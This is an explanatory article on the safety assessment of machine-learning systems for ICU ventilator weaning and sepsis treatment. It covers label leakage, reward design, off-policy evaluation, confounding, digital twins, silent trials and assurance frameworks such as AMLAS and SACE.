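Suppose the hypothetical woman with pneumonia could have breathed on her own from day 8, but her doctors waited until day 10 to extubate her. Those 48 hours are all labelled "not ready". By these labels, a network that recognised her recovery on day 8 would get 48 predictions wrong, while one that copied the delay would get them all right. The safety paper describes a false positive as a premature prediction of readiness. In these data, it could equally be a correct prediction for a patient whom staff were slow to extubate.

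Premature extubation is even harder to detect, because the researchers removed failed extubations and deaths before they split the data. The 231 test admissions include no patient who went back on the ventilator within 48 hours. The 86% accuracy was measured only on patients who were extubated successfully, but at the bedside clinicians cannot exclude the others in advance.

Some inputs may also reveal the label. Staff often change the ventilator mode and run a breathing trial because they already plan to extubate, so a network given both inputs can predict extubation with little information about the patient's lungs. All three counterfactuals required changes to both inputs. The hourly records also include periods of support without a tube, such as through a mask. If those hours are labelled "ready", the ventilator mode would reveal the label directly.

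Jia and colleagues want the network to identify likely candidates for extubation so that clinicians start a breathing trial, but a prediction that depends on a completed trial comes too late for that. A simple check would be to remove both inputs, retrain the network and measure its performance only on hours before the first breathing trial. If the AUC stayed near 0.94, that would largely answer this objection.

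### A newer model, tested in Amsterdam

Later researchers have fixed some of these problems. Zappalà, Scaravilli and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for real-time prediction*, trained a model on 5,995 intensive care stays from the same Boston hospital and tested it on 2,626 from Amsterdam. Each hour, it predicts whether the patient will come off the ventilator successfully within 24 hours. (Two other versions predict 48 and 72 hours ahead.)

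The researchers kept patients in the dataset even if they did badly after extubation. If a patient went back on the ventilator within 48 hours, they treated the whole period as one episode, so the hours before the failed extubation did not count as successful weaning. If a patient died within 48 hours of coming off the ventilator, they labelled every hour as negative. The model's score can therefore fall if it encourages a premature extubation.

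The AUC was 0.917 on other patients from Boston and 0.847 in Amsterdam. Despite the high AUC, false alarms outnumbered correct ones in Amsterdam because only about 9% of the hours there were within 24 hours of successful weaning. Of every 100 hours that the model flagged, it was right about 27 in Amsterdam and 52 in Boston. It did worse for patients over 60 and for those with neurological conditions.

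It is unclear how many of the other 73 flags were mistakes. The typical patient in Amsterdam came off the ventilator 29 hours after the first flag. The model may have flagged patients too early, or patients may have been ready before the staff recognised it. Outcome-based labels cannot show which, because clinicians still chose the day of extubation.

Zappalà and colleagues call their model preclinical and say it needs prospective testing, including a trial comparing it with usual care. Three of them work for or own shares in U-Care Medical, a Turin company, and have applied for a patent. Their full code is not public, so outsiders cannot examine the model as they can the York network.

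### From the model to the ward

A better model would still leave most of a safety case unwritten. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part that concerns a machine-learning component. Their method has six stages: define the scope, set safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a piece of the argument in GSN. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence. The weaning argument has six, two of which are reasons for choosing a method. (The counts are not strictly comparable, because the AMLAS items include system descriptions and templates.)

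Under AMLAS, developers would first need a more precise safety requirement, because "timely" has no number attached. In their cancer-screening example, Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to specify rates of true and false positives, taking into account how well human experts perform and how closely someone checks the output. A testable version might require that, of the patients the system rates as ready and staff then extubate, no more than 10 in 100 need the tube back within 48 hours, and that the system flag at least 90 in 100 patients within 12 hours of their becoming able to pass a breathing trial. (These numbers are invented.) A silent trial could check the first condition, but checking the second would require staff to test patients every few hours, whether or not they looked ready.

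Jia describes a hazard analysis method called SHARD, which covers outputs that are missing, appear when they should not or have the wrong value, as well as those that come at the wrong time. For the weaning network, an engineer might ask what the nurse sees when there has been no blood test for twelve hours. The network would reuse the last result, which may no longer be accurate.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), now in version 1.1, covers the rest. Its eight stages start from the setting in which the system will work and the dangerous situations that could arise there. The top claim has two parts, that the system is safe within its defined setting and that it remains safe outside it.

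For the weaning network, the setting might be adults ventilated for at least eight hours, in a unit that records all 25 inputs and has a nurse at each bed. The developers would have to show that the system detects when it has left that setting, for example because a patient has a new brain injury or the records system has failed, and then hands over safely. They would also have to consider the people around it because, as the University of York notes, an AI tool in healthcare joins a pathway with many staff and care options. A prediction of readiness at 3 am may be accurate and still lead to harm if nobody on duty is skilled enough to replace the tube.

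In March 2025, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced the BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded), which combines AMLAS and SACE in one safety argument. It also covers interactions between people and machines, and calls for the people affected to take part in the assessment. Jia co-wrote it.

None of these methods defines how safe is safe enough. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition already exists. They warn that producing one can be extremely difficult, partly because people may tolerate more or less risk from a machine than from a person. For weaning, the definition would have to include how many extra reintubations are acceptable for each day of ventilation saved.

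## VentPilot and other systems that learn ventilator settings from patient records

The York network learned when staff in Boston had removed breathing tubes, including the times they were late. Reinforcement learning instead uses the same kind of records to estimate which decisions led to better results, and recommends those even where doctors usually did something else. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University used this method to train VentPilot to recommend ventilator settings, and published their work in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Patients whose care resembled VentPilot's advice had three to five more ventilator-free days than other patients, but the comparison was retrospective, so VentPilot had not influenced their care.

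### States, actions and rewards

Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded cases, without trying anything on patients. Developers divide each patient's record into time steps. At each step, the patient is in a state (her measurements and current ventilator settings) and staff take an action, such as lowering pressure support. A formula written by the developers then gives a reward, in points, for what happened next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The system searches for the policy that would collect the most points over a patient's whole stay.

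Lowering support may bring no benefit until days later, so the system has to credit early actions with their later results. It does this by estimating a Q-value for each combination of state and action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking that action and choosing well from then on. Q-learning corrects these estimates step by step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

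Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the next state. The "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions available in *s*′. The learning rate *α* controls how far one record moves the estimate, and the discount *γ* makes later rewards count for slightly less.

The hypothetical woman with pneumonia has a pressure support of 12 cmH2O on day 8. Her doctors lower it to 7, and on day 9 they extubate her successfully. The developers subtract 1 point for each further day on the ventilator, give 10 points for a successful extubation and subtract 20 for a failed one. All these numbers are invented. Every Q-value starts at 0, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9.

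The calculation works backwards. Extubation on day 9 gets a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and lowering support on day 8 gets 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.75. Lowering support lost a point, but its value is positive because it led to extubation.

With thousands of records, the values settle near averages. If extubation from a support of 7 succeeds nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. If extubation is the best option on day 9, lowering support on day 8 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. If keeping her support at 12 is worth only 3, the policy lowers it.

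### How many points should a failed extubation cost?

Suppose her doctors could also wait until day 10, when extubation would succeed 95 times in 100. Waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) = 6.65 points, slightly less than the 7 points for extubating on day 9, so the policy extubates. If the developers subtract 60 points for a failure instead of 20, extubating on day 9 is worth 3 points and waiting is worth 4.85, so the policy waits, although the patients and their records are the same.

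The switch happens at a penalty of about 26 points. More data would give better estimates of how often extubation fails, but could not determine whether 20 or 60 is the right penalty. The penalty reflects a judgment about how bad a failed extubation is. Doctors disagree about this, and few of them will see the formula that contains the penalty.

Some rewards have unintended side effects. A point for every four hours of normal blood oxygen would favour longer ventilation, since ten days on the ventilator would earn 60 points and eight days only 48. A reward based only on survival would not penalise a policy that kept every survivor on the ventilator for a needless week. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work for relying on mortality.

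Researchers have tried to make the choice of reward less arbitrary. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, compared seven learning algorithms under five rewards. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, proposed cross off-policy evaluation, which scores a policy under rewards other than the one it learned from. A policy that does well under only one set of reward weights deserves suspicion, but doing well under several does not prove that a policy is good if the rewards all omit the same factor, such as whether the patient can cough.

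Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from doctors' behaviour, so developers do not have to choose its values themselves. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) lists a 2019 study that applied this technique to weaning. However, if doctors tended to extubate late, the reward that best explains their decisions will probably favour waiting.

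### From weaning to ventilator settings

In 2017, Prasad and colleagues published *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, an early attempt to learn weaning decisions from the records of patients who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. Every ten minutes, their system had to choose whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, they based the reward on a weaning protocol from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and penalized each additional hour of ventilation. A high score therefore partly reflected agreement with one hospital's protocol.

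Later researchers mostly turned from when to stop ventilation to how to set the ventilator. The settings still affect weaning, because a patient whose oxygen or PEEP setting is too high does not qualify for a breathing trial until someone lowers it.

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues presented VentAI in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021). It recommends PEEP, inspired oxygen and breath size every four hours. They built and tested it on 11,943 periods of ventilation, using 44 measurements to describe each patient, and then tested it on about 25,000 more from a second database. They estimated an average return (total reward) of 83.3 points for VentAI and 51.1 for the doctors. These points measure the system's own reward, not the percentage of patients who would survive.

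VentAI recommended small breaths, of 5 to 7.5 ml per kilogram, about three times as often as doctors chose them, and larger breaths about half as often. It also avoided high levels of oxygen. This advice is sensible by current standards, but a doctor could get much of it from a guideline on protecting the lungs. VentAI also recommended more changes to the settings per patient than clinicians made, which would mean more work for staff who adjust the ventilator by hand.

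VentAI stored its Q-values in a table. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepVent, which replaced the table with a neural network. A network can estimate values for patients unlike any in the records, which is useful but risky because nobody can check those estimates against a real case. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) limited that risk in a system called EZ-Vent by keeping its choices close to actions in the data. They judged the system by hospital mortality.

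### VentPilot's extra ventilator-free days

VentPilot's developers built the system from the records of 3,002 adults, then tested it on the records of 283 adults at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. In each test group, they compared patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations with patients whose care was further from them. After they weighted the data to make the two sets of patients more alike, care closer to the recommendations was associated with 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

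VentPilot also incorporates the preferences of intensive care doctors. This could correct some of the flaws of a purely numerical reward, because doctors can object to a policy that scores well but makes no clinical sense. But if the preferences are part of the reward, a good score partly measures how well the policy matches what the consulted doctors like, and a different panel might have produced a different policy.

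*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a ventilator adviser that learns each clinician's preferences, within safety limits that are the same for everyone. Doctors may find such advice easier to accept, but two doctors could get different recommendations for the same patient, and a tester would have no single policy to evaluate.

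The similar findings in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic make it less likely that VentPilot's result is specific to one hospital. They do not show that its advice helps patients, because nobody assigned patients to receive it. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, makes this objection in Nonalgorithmic. Doctors may have chosen a setting because of a change that the records captured poorly. Their settings may also have matched the algorithm's more often in patients who were easier to manage.

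A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are easy to ventilate and average 20 ventilator-free days, while 500 are difficult and average 10. The settings don't affect the number of ventilator-free days in either group. Doctors' settings match the system's recommendations for 80% of the easy patients but only 40% of the difficult ones, who need something unusual.

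| | Easy patients | Difficult patients | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care resembled the advice | 400 | 200 | 16.7 |
| Care did not resemble it | 100 | 300 | 12.5 |

The patients whose care resembled the advice did better by 4.2 days, which lies between VentPilot's two results, even though the advice was useless.

Weighting can remove this gap if the records show which patients were difficult. The analyst weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability that a patient of that difficulty would receive the same care. A difficult patient whose care resembled the advice counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 patients, and an easy one as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each row of the table then represents 500 easy and 500 difficult patients, and both averages become 15. If the difficulty showed only in something nobody recorded, such as thick secretions or a doctor's sense that the patient was tiring,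 the weights are wrong and some of the gap remains.

Recovery itself may also produce agreement between doctors and the policy. As a patient improves, doctors lower her oxygen and PEEP, and a sensible policy recommends lower settings too. If the researchers measure agreement over the whole stay, patients who recover early may spend more of their stay in states where almost everyone agrees on the settings.

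*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* presents the same kind of evidence for a system for patients waking from general anaesthesia. It reports that outcomes were worse when the clinicians' ventilation differed more from the model's. But patients who wake badly need unusual care, so their outcomes might have been worse whether or not the model was right.

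VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and impact. Bihorac agrees that VentPilot is promising enough to deserve this evaluation, so she and the developers disagree less about the next step than readers of the headline figures might expect.

### When the records run out

An obvious way to evaluate a policy is to find past patients whose doctors happened to do exactly what it recommends, and see how they fared. But the number of such patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose that doctors match the policy with probability 0.9 at each of 20 four-hour steps, or a little over three days. Treatment would then match the policy throughout for about 122 of every 1,000 patients (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122). With a probability of 0.7, it would do so for fewer than one in 1,000 (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008).

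This calculation treats the steps as independent. A doctor who agrees with the policy on Monday is more likely to agree on Tuesday, so more patients would match than it predicts. Still, the number of matches falls quickly as stays get longer, and better weaning would matter most for patients with long stays.

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate how a new policy would have performed from records of patients treated under another one. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy's choices, so that they also represent patients whose treatment did not. If doctors had a 0.9 chance of choosing the policy's action at each step, a patient whose treatment matched for all 20 steps gets a weight of 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8. If the chance was 0.7, the weight is about 1,250. The entire estimate could then depend on one patient, and if she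 died of an unrelated cause, the policy would appear to perform very badly.

Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use the effective sample size to detect this problem. It estimates how many equally weighted patients would give as much information as the weighted ones. A common formula is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is each patient's weight. If 50 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 100² / 2,550, or about 4, so a report that gave only the actual count of 51 would be badly misleading. Volkers and colleagues find that importance sampling becomes less reliable as the learned policy differs more from what clinicians did.

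Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, argue that common methods give estimates that vary widely or are hard to interpret. They propose matching, which compares similar patients who received different treatments. Clinicians can inspect the matched patients to judge whether the comparison is fair. But matching cannot account for unrecorded differences between patients either, and it cannot evaluate a recommended treatment that no similar patient received.

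VentPilot's developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which does not need patients who match throughout. It works like Q-learning, except that it looks up the action that the policy would choose next, *π*(*s*′), instead of the best-valued one:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *π*(*s*′))

The method can combine parts of different patients' stays. If some patients had their support lowered from 12 to 7, and others were extubated at 7, it can estimate the value of doing both even if no patient had both. This works only if the recorded state contains everything that matters. A patient who reached a support of 7 within an hour and one who took a week may then have identical readings but very different reserves of strength.

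VentPilot's policy scored better by this method than the doctors' recorded decisions. This result is measured in points of reward and is separate from the 5.0 and 3.1 days. It is less reliable if the policy often recommends actions that doctors rarely took, because the neural network or other model that estimates the Q-values then has little data for estimating the value of those actions. Errors at late steps then carry over into the estimates for earlier ones.

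### Staying close to what doctors did

Q-learning tends to make these guesses too optimistic. The "max" in its update selects the highest estimate, and estimates for actions with little data are more likely to be far too high. Doctors also avoid dangerous actions, so the records contain few examples of the harm those actions cause.

Conservative Q-learning, which DeepVent uses, adds a penalty during training. For each recorded state, the penalty is

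log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, recorded action)

where the sum runs over all available actions. Suppose that doctors took an action with a value of 5, and the only alternative has a value of 8. The penalty is 3.05, so training pushes the 8 down. If the alternative has a value of 2, the penalty is only 0.05 and little changes. An unfamiliar action therefore needs strong support from the data before the policy will recommend it.

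EZ-Vent uses a related method, batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out actions that are unlikely given the records. *medR* (2026), which is mainly about designing better rewards, applies the same method to ventilation, using records of 2,168 patients from several hospitals.

Both methods reduce unsupported guesses, but neither corrects for confounding. Suppose that doctors mostly gave high PEEP to the sickest patients, many of whom died. The records then contain many examples of high PEEP, so a conservative method applies no extra caution and may still learn that high PEEP is harmful. Staying close to the records also limits how much the policy can improve on the doctors' decisions. If doctors almost never extubated drowsy patients, a conservative system will not recommend extubating them, even if some would have done well.

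Other researchers add explicit limits. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* mentions systems that build clinical guidelines into the reward or attach a measure of uncertainty to each recommendation. A group working on sepsis retrained its policy with penalties for dangerous decisions.

Ventilator settings pose a further problem because most are continuous, while a few, such as the mode, are choices from a list. Developers often convert all the settings into discrete levels. With seven levels each, three settings give 343 combinations, and six give 117,649. Most of those combinations would never appear in the records. Levels are also crude, since someone must still pick a number within a range such as "5 to 7 cmH2O".

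Yousuf and colleagues address this in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026) by adapting learning methods to handle continuous and discrete settings together. Their system recommends six settings. Part of the solution is to estimate values for each setting separately and then combine them. With seven levels per setting, this would require 42 values instead of 117,649. But if the values are simply added, the result cannot represent how settings interact. For example, a small breath can be safe at 25 breaths a minute and dangerous at 10.

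Yousuf and colleagues developed their reward with clinicians and used multi-objective optimisation to choose its weights. This technique looks for solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse, and there are usually several. For example, one set of weights might produce a policy with excellent oxygen levels and very long ventilation, while another produces slightly worse oxygen levels and much shorter ventilation. Clinicians can see this trade-off, but they still have to choose between the policies, and different groups might reasonably choose differently.

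### Testing on digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular patient. Researchers can lower its PEEP, calculate the effect on its oxygen and carbon dioxide, then reset it and try something else. They can also simulate extubating the same patient on Monday and on Tuesday, a comparison that patient records cannot provide. Yu and colleagues trained a policy on recorded data and then tested it on digital twins of patients with respiratory failure.

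A good twin can expose serious errors. If a policy lets carbon dioxide climb to a dangerous level in a simulated patient, its developers should fix it before anyone tries it on a real one. A clean result is less informative, because the twin can only show the kinds of harm that its builders included. If a twin models the lungs and blood gases in detail but not the fatigue of the breathing muscles, a policy could lower its support to almost nothing and the twin would keep breathing, so the test would miss the central hazard of weaning.

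Developers who design both the reward and the simulator may also build the same belief into each. If they believe that smaller breaths are always safer, they may reward small breaths and build digital twins whose lungs suffer less damage as breaths shrink. The policy would then pass the test even if the belief were false.

Li, Li and Li (2026) describe a stricter version of this problem in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of systems for managing heart pumps. They argue that a simulator "cannot independently certify a policy optimized against it". In one study they discuss, researchers used data from 379 patients to develop a policy for weaning patients off a heart pump, and estimated its value only inside a simulator fitted to the same group's records. Yu and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by training on records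 and testing on twins. How independent that test is depends on whether the twins are built from separate physiological knowledge or from the same data as the policy.

The source matters for Chang and Kuo's simulator because it has no equations for the lungs and relies on patient records to predict what happens when a doctor changes a setting. It looks up recorded patients in a similar state who had the same change, and picks the next state according to how often each state followed. Anyone can inspect the cases behind a prediction, which is an advantage over a neural network. But if doctors lowered PEEP mainly in patients who were visibly recovering, simulated patients will tend to recover whenever the policy lowers their PEEP, so a policy could earn a high score by lowering it for everyone.

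Li and colleagues also warn that a retrospective analyst may use information that was not available at the bedside. A blood sample taken at 8:00 may have no result until 8:40. If the database lists the result under 8:00, the policy appears to make its 8:00 decision using a result that no doctor had yet. A digital twin fitted to the patient's whole stay would have the same flaw, because it would already reflect how her lungs behaved later.

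### Advice that nobody sees

Developers can also run a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but clinicians do not see them. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned silent trial with 530 patients at European hospitals. The system used conservative Q-learning to learn from about 10,000 intensive care stays in three public databases. It will recommend PEEP, oxygen, breathing rate and either breath size or pressure.

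The main result will be the proportion of time that the clinicians' settings fall within the range IntelliLung recommends. Theilen and colleagues say that neither current practice nor the guidelines are a gold standard, that disagreement is not evidence of a worse system, and that complete agreement is not desirable. They set no level of agreement that would count as success.

The study can therefore show whether the software copes with live data, in which measurements arrive late or not at all, and whether its advice stays plausible, but not whether the advice is good. Agreement also depends on how wide the recommended ranges are, since a system that always recommended a PEEP between 5 and 15 would agree with most doctors most of the time. Theilen and colleagues also plan what they call an exploratory analysis, which would compare survival and ventilator-free days between patients with high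 and low agreement, the same kind of comparison as VentPilot's.

The disagreements may be the most useful result. The researchers will record "missed opportunities", which are times when a patient has breaths above 8 ml per kilogram and a PEEP below 5. If IntelliLung would have corrected most of these, that would be a specific reason to test it further, and doctors could review each case.

To find out whether such advice helps, researchers would have to randomise patients to care with or without it, as in the ACTiVE trial of a closed-loop ventilator. This is feasible, because researchers have already run such a trial, reported in *Frontiers in Medicine*, for an adviser built on a physiological model. ACTiVE's researchers planned for about 1,200 patients to detect a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, and the number required falls with the square of the difference. If VentPilot's advice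 gave every patient 3.1 more ventilator-free days, about 300 patients might therefore be enough under the same assumptions.

In practice the trial would need more patients. Many patients already receive care that resembles VentPilot's advice, so they have little to gain from using VentPilot. If they make up half the trial, the average benefit would be about 1.5 days even if the other half gained the full 3.1, and the trial would again need about 1,200 patients. It would need still more if doctors ignored some of the recommendations.

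## The AI Clinician for sepsis: testing against agreed dangerous decisions

Few learned treatment systems have reached a trial on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* includes a review of 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three had a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data. Developers therefore need ways to catch dangerous advice before anyone acts on it. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of York tried one such method on the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. They listed decisions that doctors could agree were dangerous, rather than looking for the best dose, which doctors dispute.

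### A treatment with no agreed dose

Sepsis can lower the blood pressure so far that organs get too little blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that squeeze the blood vessels. Too much fluid can also damage organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. The traditional target is a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes growing recognition that one target does not suit every patient, and continuing debate about how to balance fluid and vasopressors. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recent trials have not settled whether it is better to give fluid generously or to restrict it early on.

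Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial published the AI Clinician in 2018. They trained it on the records of 17,083 patients from the Boston database also used for the York weaning network, using reinforcement learning, as VentPilot's developers did later. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later.

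*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 argument that this method may learn to recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients. Many of them die whatever doctors do, so the method gives the usual treatments low values. It can give a rare treatment a high value just because a few patients happened to survive it.

Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, that for some frail patients sepsis is part of dying, and that recording every death as a failure biases models towards more aggressive treatment.

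As of late 2026, no randomised trial has tested the AI Clinician. A first study, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes it as a silent trial in "shadow mode". It was due to enrol 15 patients and finish by August 2024, but DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists its status as unknown. A second study, XP2, would run the system at the bedside in four London units to see whether a large randomised trial is feasible. A 2026 registry copy, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, still lists it as not yet enrolling, though such entries can be out of date.

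### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked clinical experts to define situations in which a patient was probably getting far too little or far too much of either treatment. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. People can tell that a car that does this needs fixing without knowing the ideal route, although a car that never does it may still be unsafe.

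The table shows the four scenarios and how often clinicians made the dangerous decision when the situation arose. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
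| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or more | The maximum fluid dose, over 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The AI Clinician made the dangerous choice less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern.

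The overall difference was small. Of 984,269 decision points, clinicians made one of the four dangerous decisions at 21,489 (2.2%) and the AI Clinician at 20,079, about 7% fewer. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than their published total, perhaps because some decisions fit two scenarios or because one of the figures is wrong. The significance test treats every decision as independent, although one patient can contribute many, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

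Scenario A accounts for most of the clinicians' dangerous decisions and is the hardest to interpret. If clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, either care in Boston was very poor or many of these decisions had a good reason. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients got the "unsafe" decision, and found that in scenario A these patients tended to be less ill. Doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading in a patient who was otherwise doing well. Some dying patients also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. Some decisions in scenario B may also have had a good reason, because a patient with bleeding around the brain may need a high blood pressure.

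A system that treats more of these patients gets a better safety score, even where the doctor was right to withhold treatment. The experts agreed on the rule, but it uses only three or four measurements and leaves out facts that would change their minds about a particular patient. Asking doctors to review a sample of the flagged decisions, with the full notes, would show how often this happens.

### A 30-point penalty

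Festor and colleagues then changed the reward to penalise each dangerous decision in the training records and retrained the system. By trial and error, they settled on a penalty of 30 points, which was enough to change its behaviour.

Suppose that in one state the system values withholding treatment at 80 points and giving it at 60. Withholding could easily get a high value if doctors mostly withheld treatment from patients who were going to survive anyway. A 30-point penalty reduces the value of withholding to 50, so the system switches to giving treatment. If the system valued treatment at only 45, it would still withhold it despite the penalty.

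The retrained system made 18,929 dangerous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Many must have been in scenario A, because the other three scenarios would account for only 7,164 even if the system matched the clinicians' rates in B and D and was wrong every time in C. That leaves 11,765 in scenario A, so the system still recommended little or no treatment in at least 40% of the cases with a mean blood pressure below 55.

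Grouping patients into 750 states may be part of the reason. The system makes one recommendation per state, and a patient with a blood pressure of 52 may share a state with others at 65. A penalty can change the recommendation for the whole group, but not for that patient alone.

A fixed rule could block the recommendation instead. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that developers should not express strict clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. Blocking would bring the count in scenario A to zero. But someone would have to decide what the system should display instead, and the block would also apply to the dying patient for whom more treatment is wrong.

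Festor and colleagues report that the penalties did not substantially harm performance. The retrained system scored 90 points in off-policy evaluation, against 99.5 for the original and about 0 for clinicians. They point out that part of the fall is automatic, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The high scores are a bigger problem, because if survival was worth 100 points, as they suggest, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients with sepsis died, which is not believable. These scores are therefore poor evidence that the safer version treats patients as well as the original.

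The safety counts come from the training data, and the retrained system was tested on the same four scenarios used to penalise it during retraining. A stronger test would use patients from another hospital and include some dangers that the developers had not seen.

### Sudden changes of dose

Each of the four scenarios tests a single decision, but some dangers can only be seen by looking at two decisions together. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) had already examined one such danger in another machine-learning system for sepsis, also trained on the Boston records.

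They first described the workflow, in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then analysed the delivery of vasopressors using the guide words of the SHARD method. They identified six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. They left out the guide word "early", and so listed no hazard for early treatment, because researchers were still studying whether to give vasopressors sooner.

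The team concentrated on sudden changes in the dose of noradrenaline. The drug's half-life is seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make the blood pressure collapse and a sharp increase can disturb the heart's rhythm. They found 19 possible causes of sudden changes, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts bad advice because it comes from a computer. They used these causes to derive a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice".

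To test it, they counted the patients whose consecutive doses differed at least once by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is roughly a jump from no drug to the highest of the system's five dose levels, or back.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original system | 756 (35%) |
| Retrained system | 170 (8%) |

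Before retraining, Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They added the change from the previous dose to the system's inputs, and they added a term to the error that training tries to minimise:

*λ* max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for any change up to 0.75 and then grows with the size of the change. The constant *λ* sets the term's weight.

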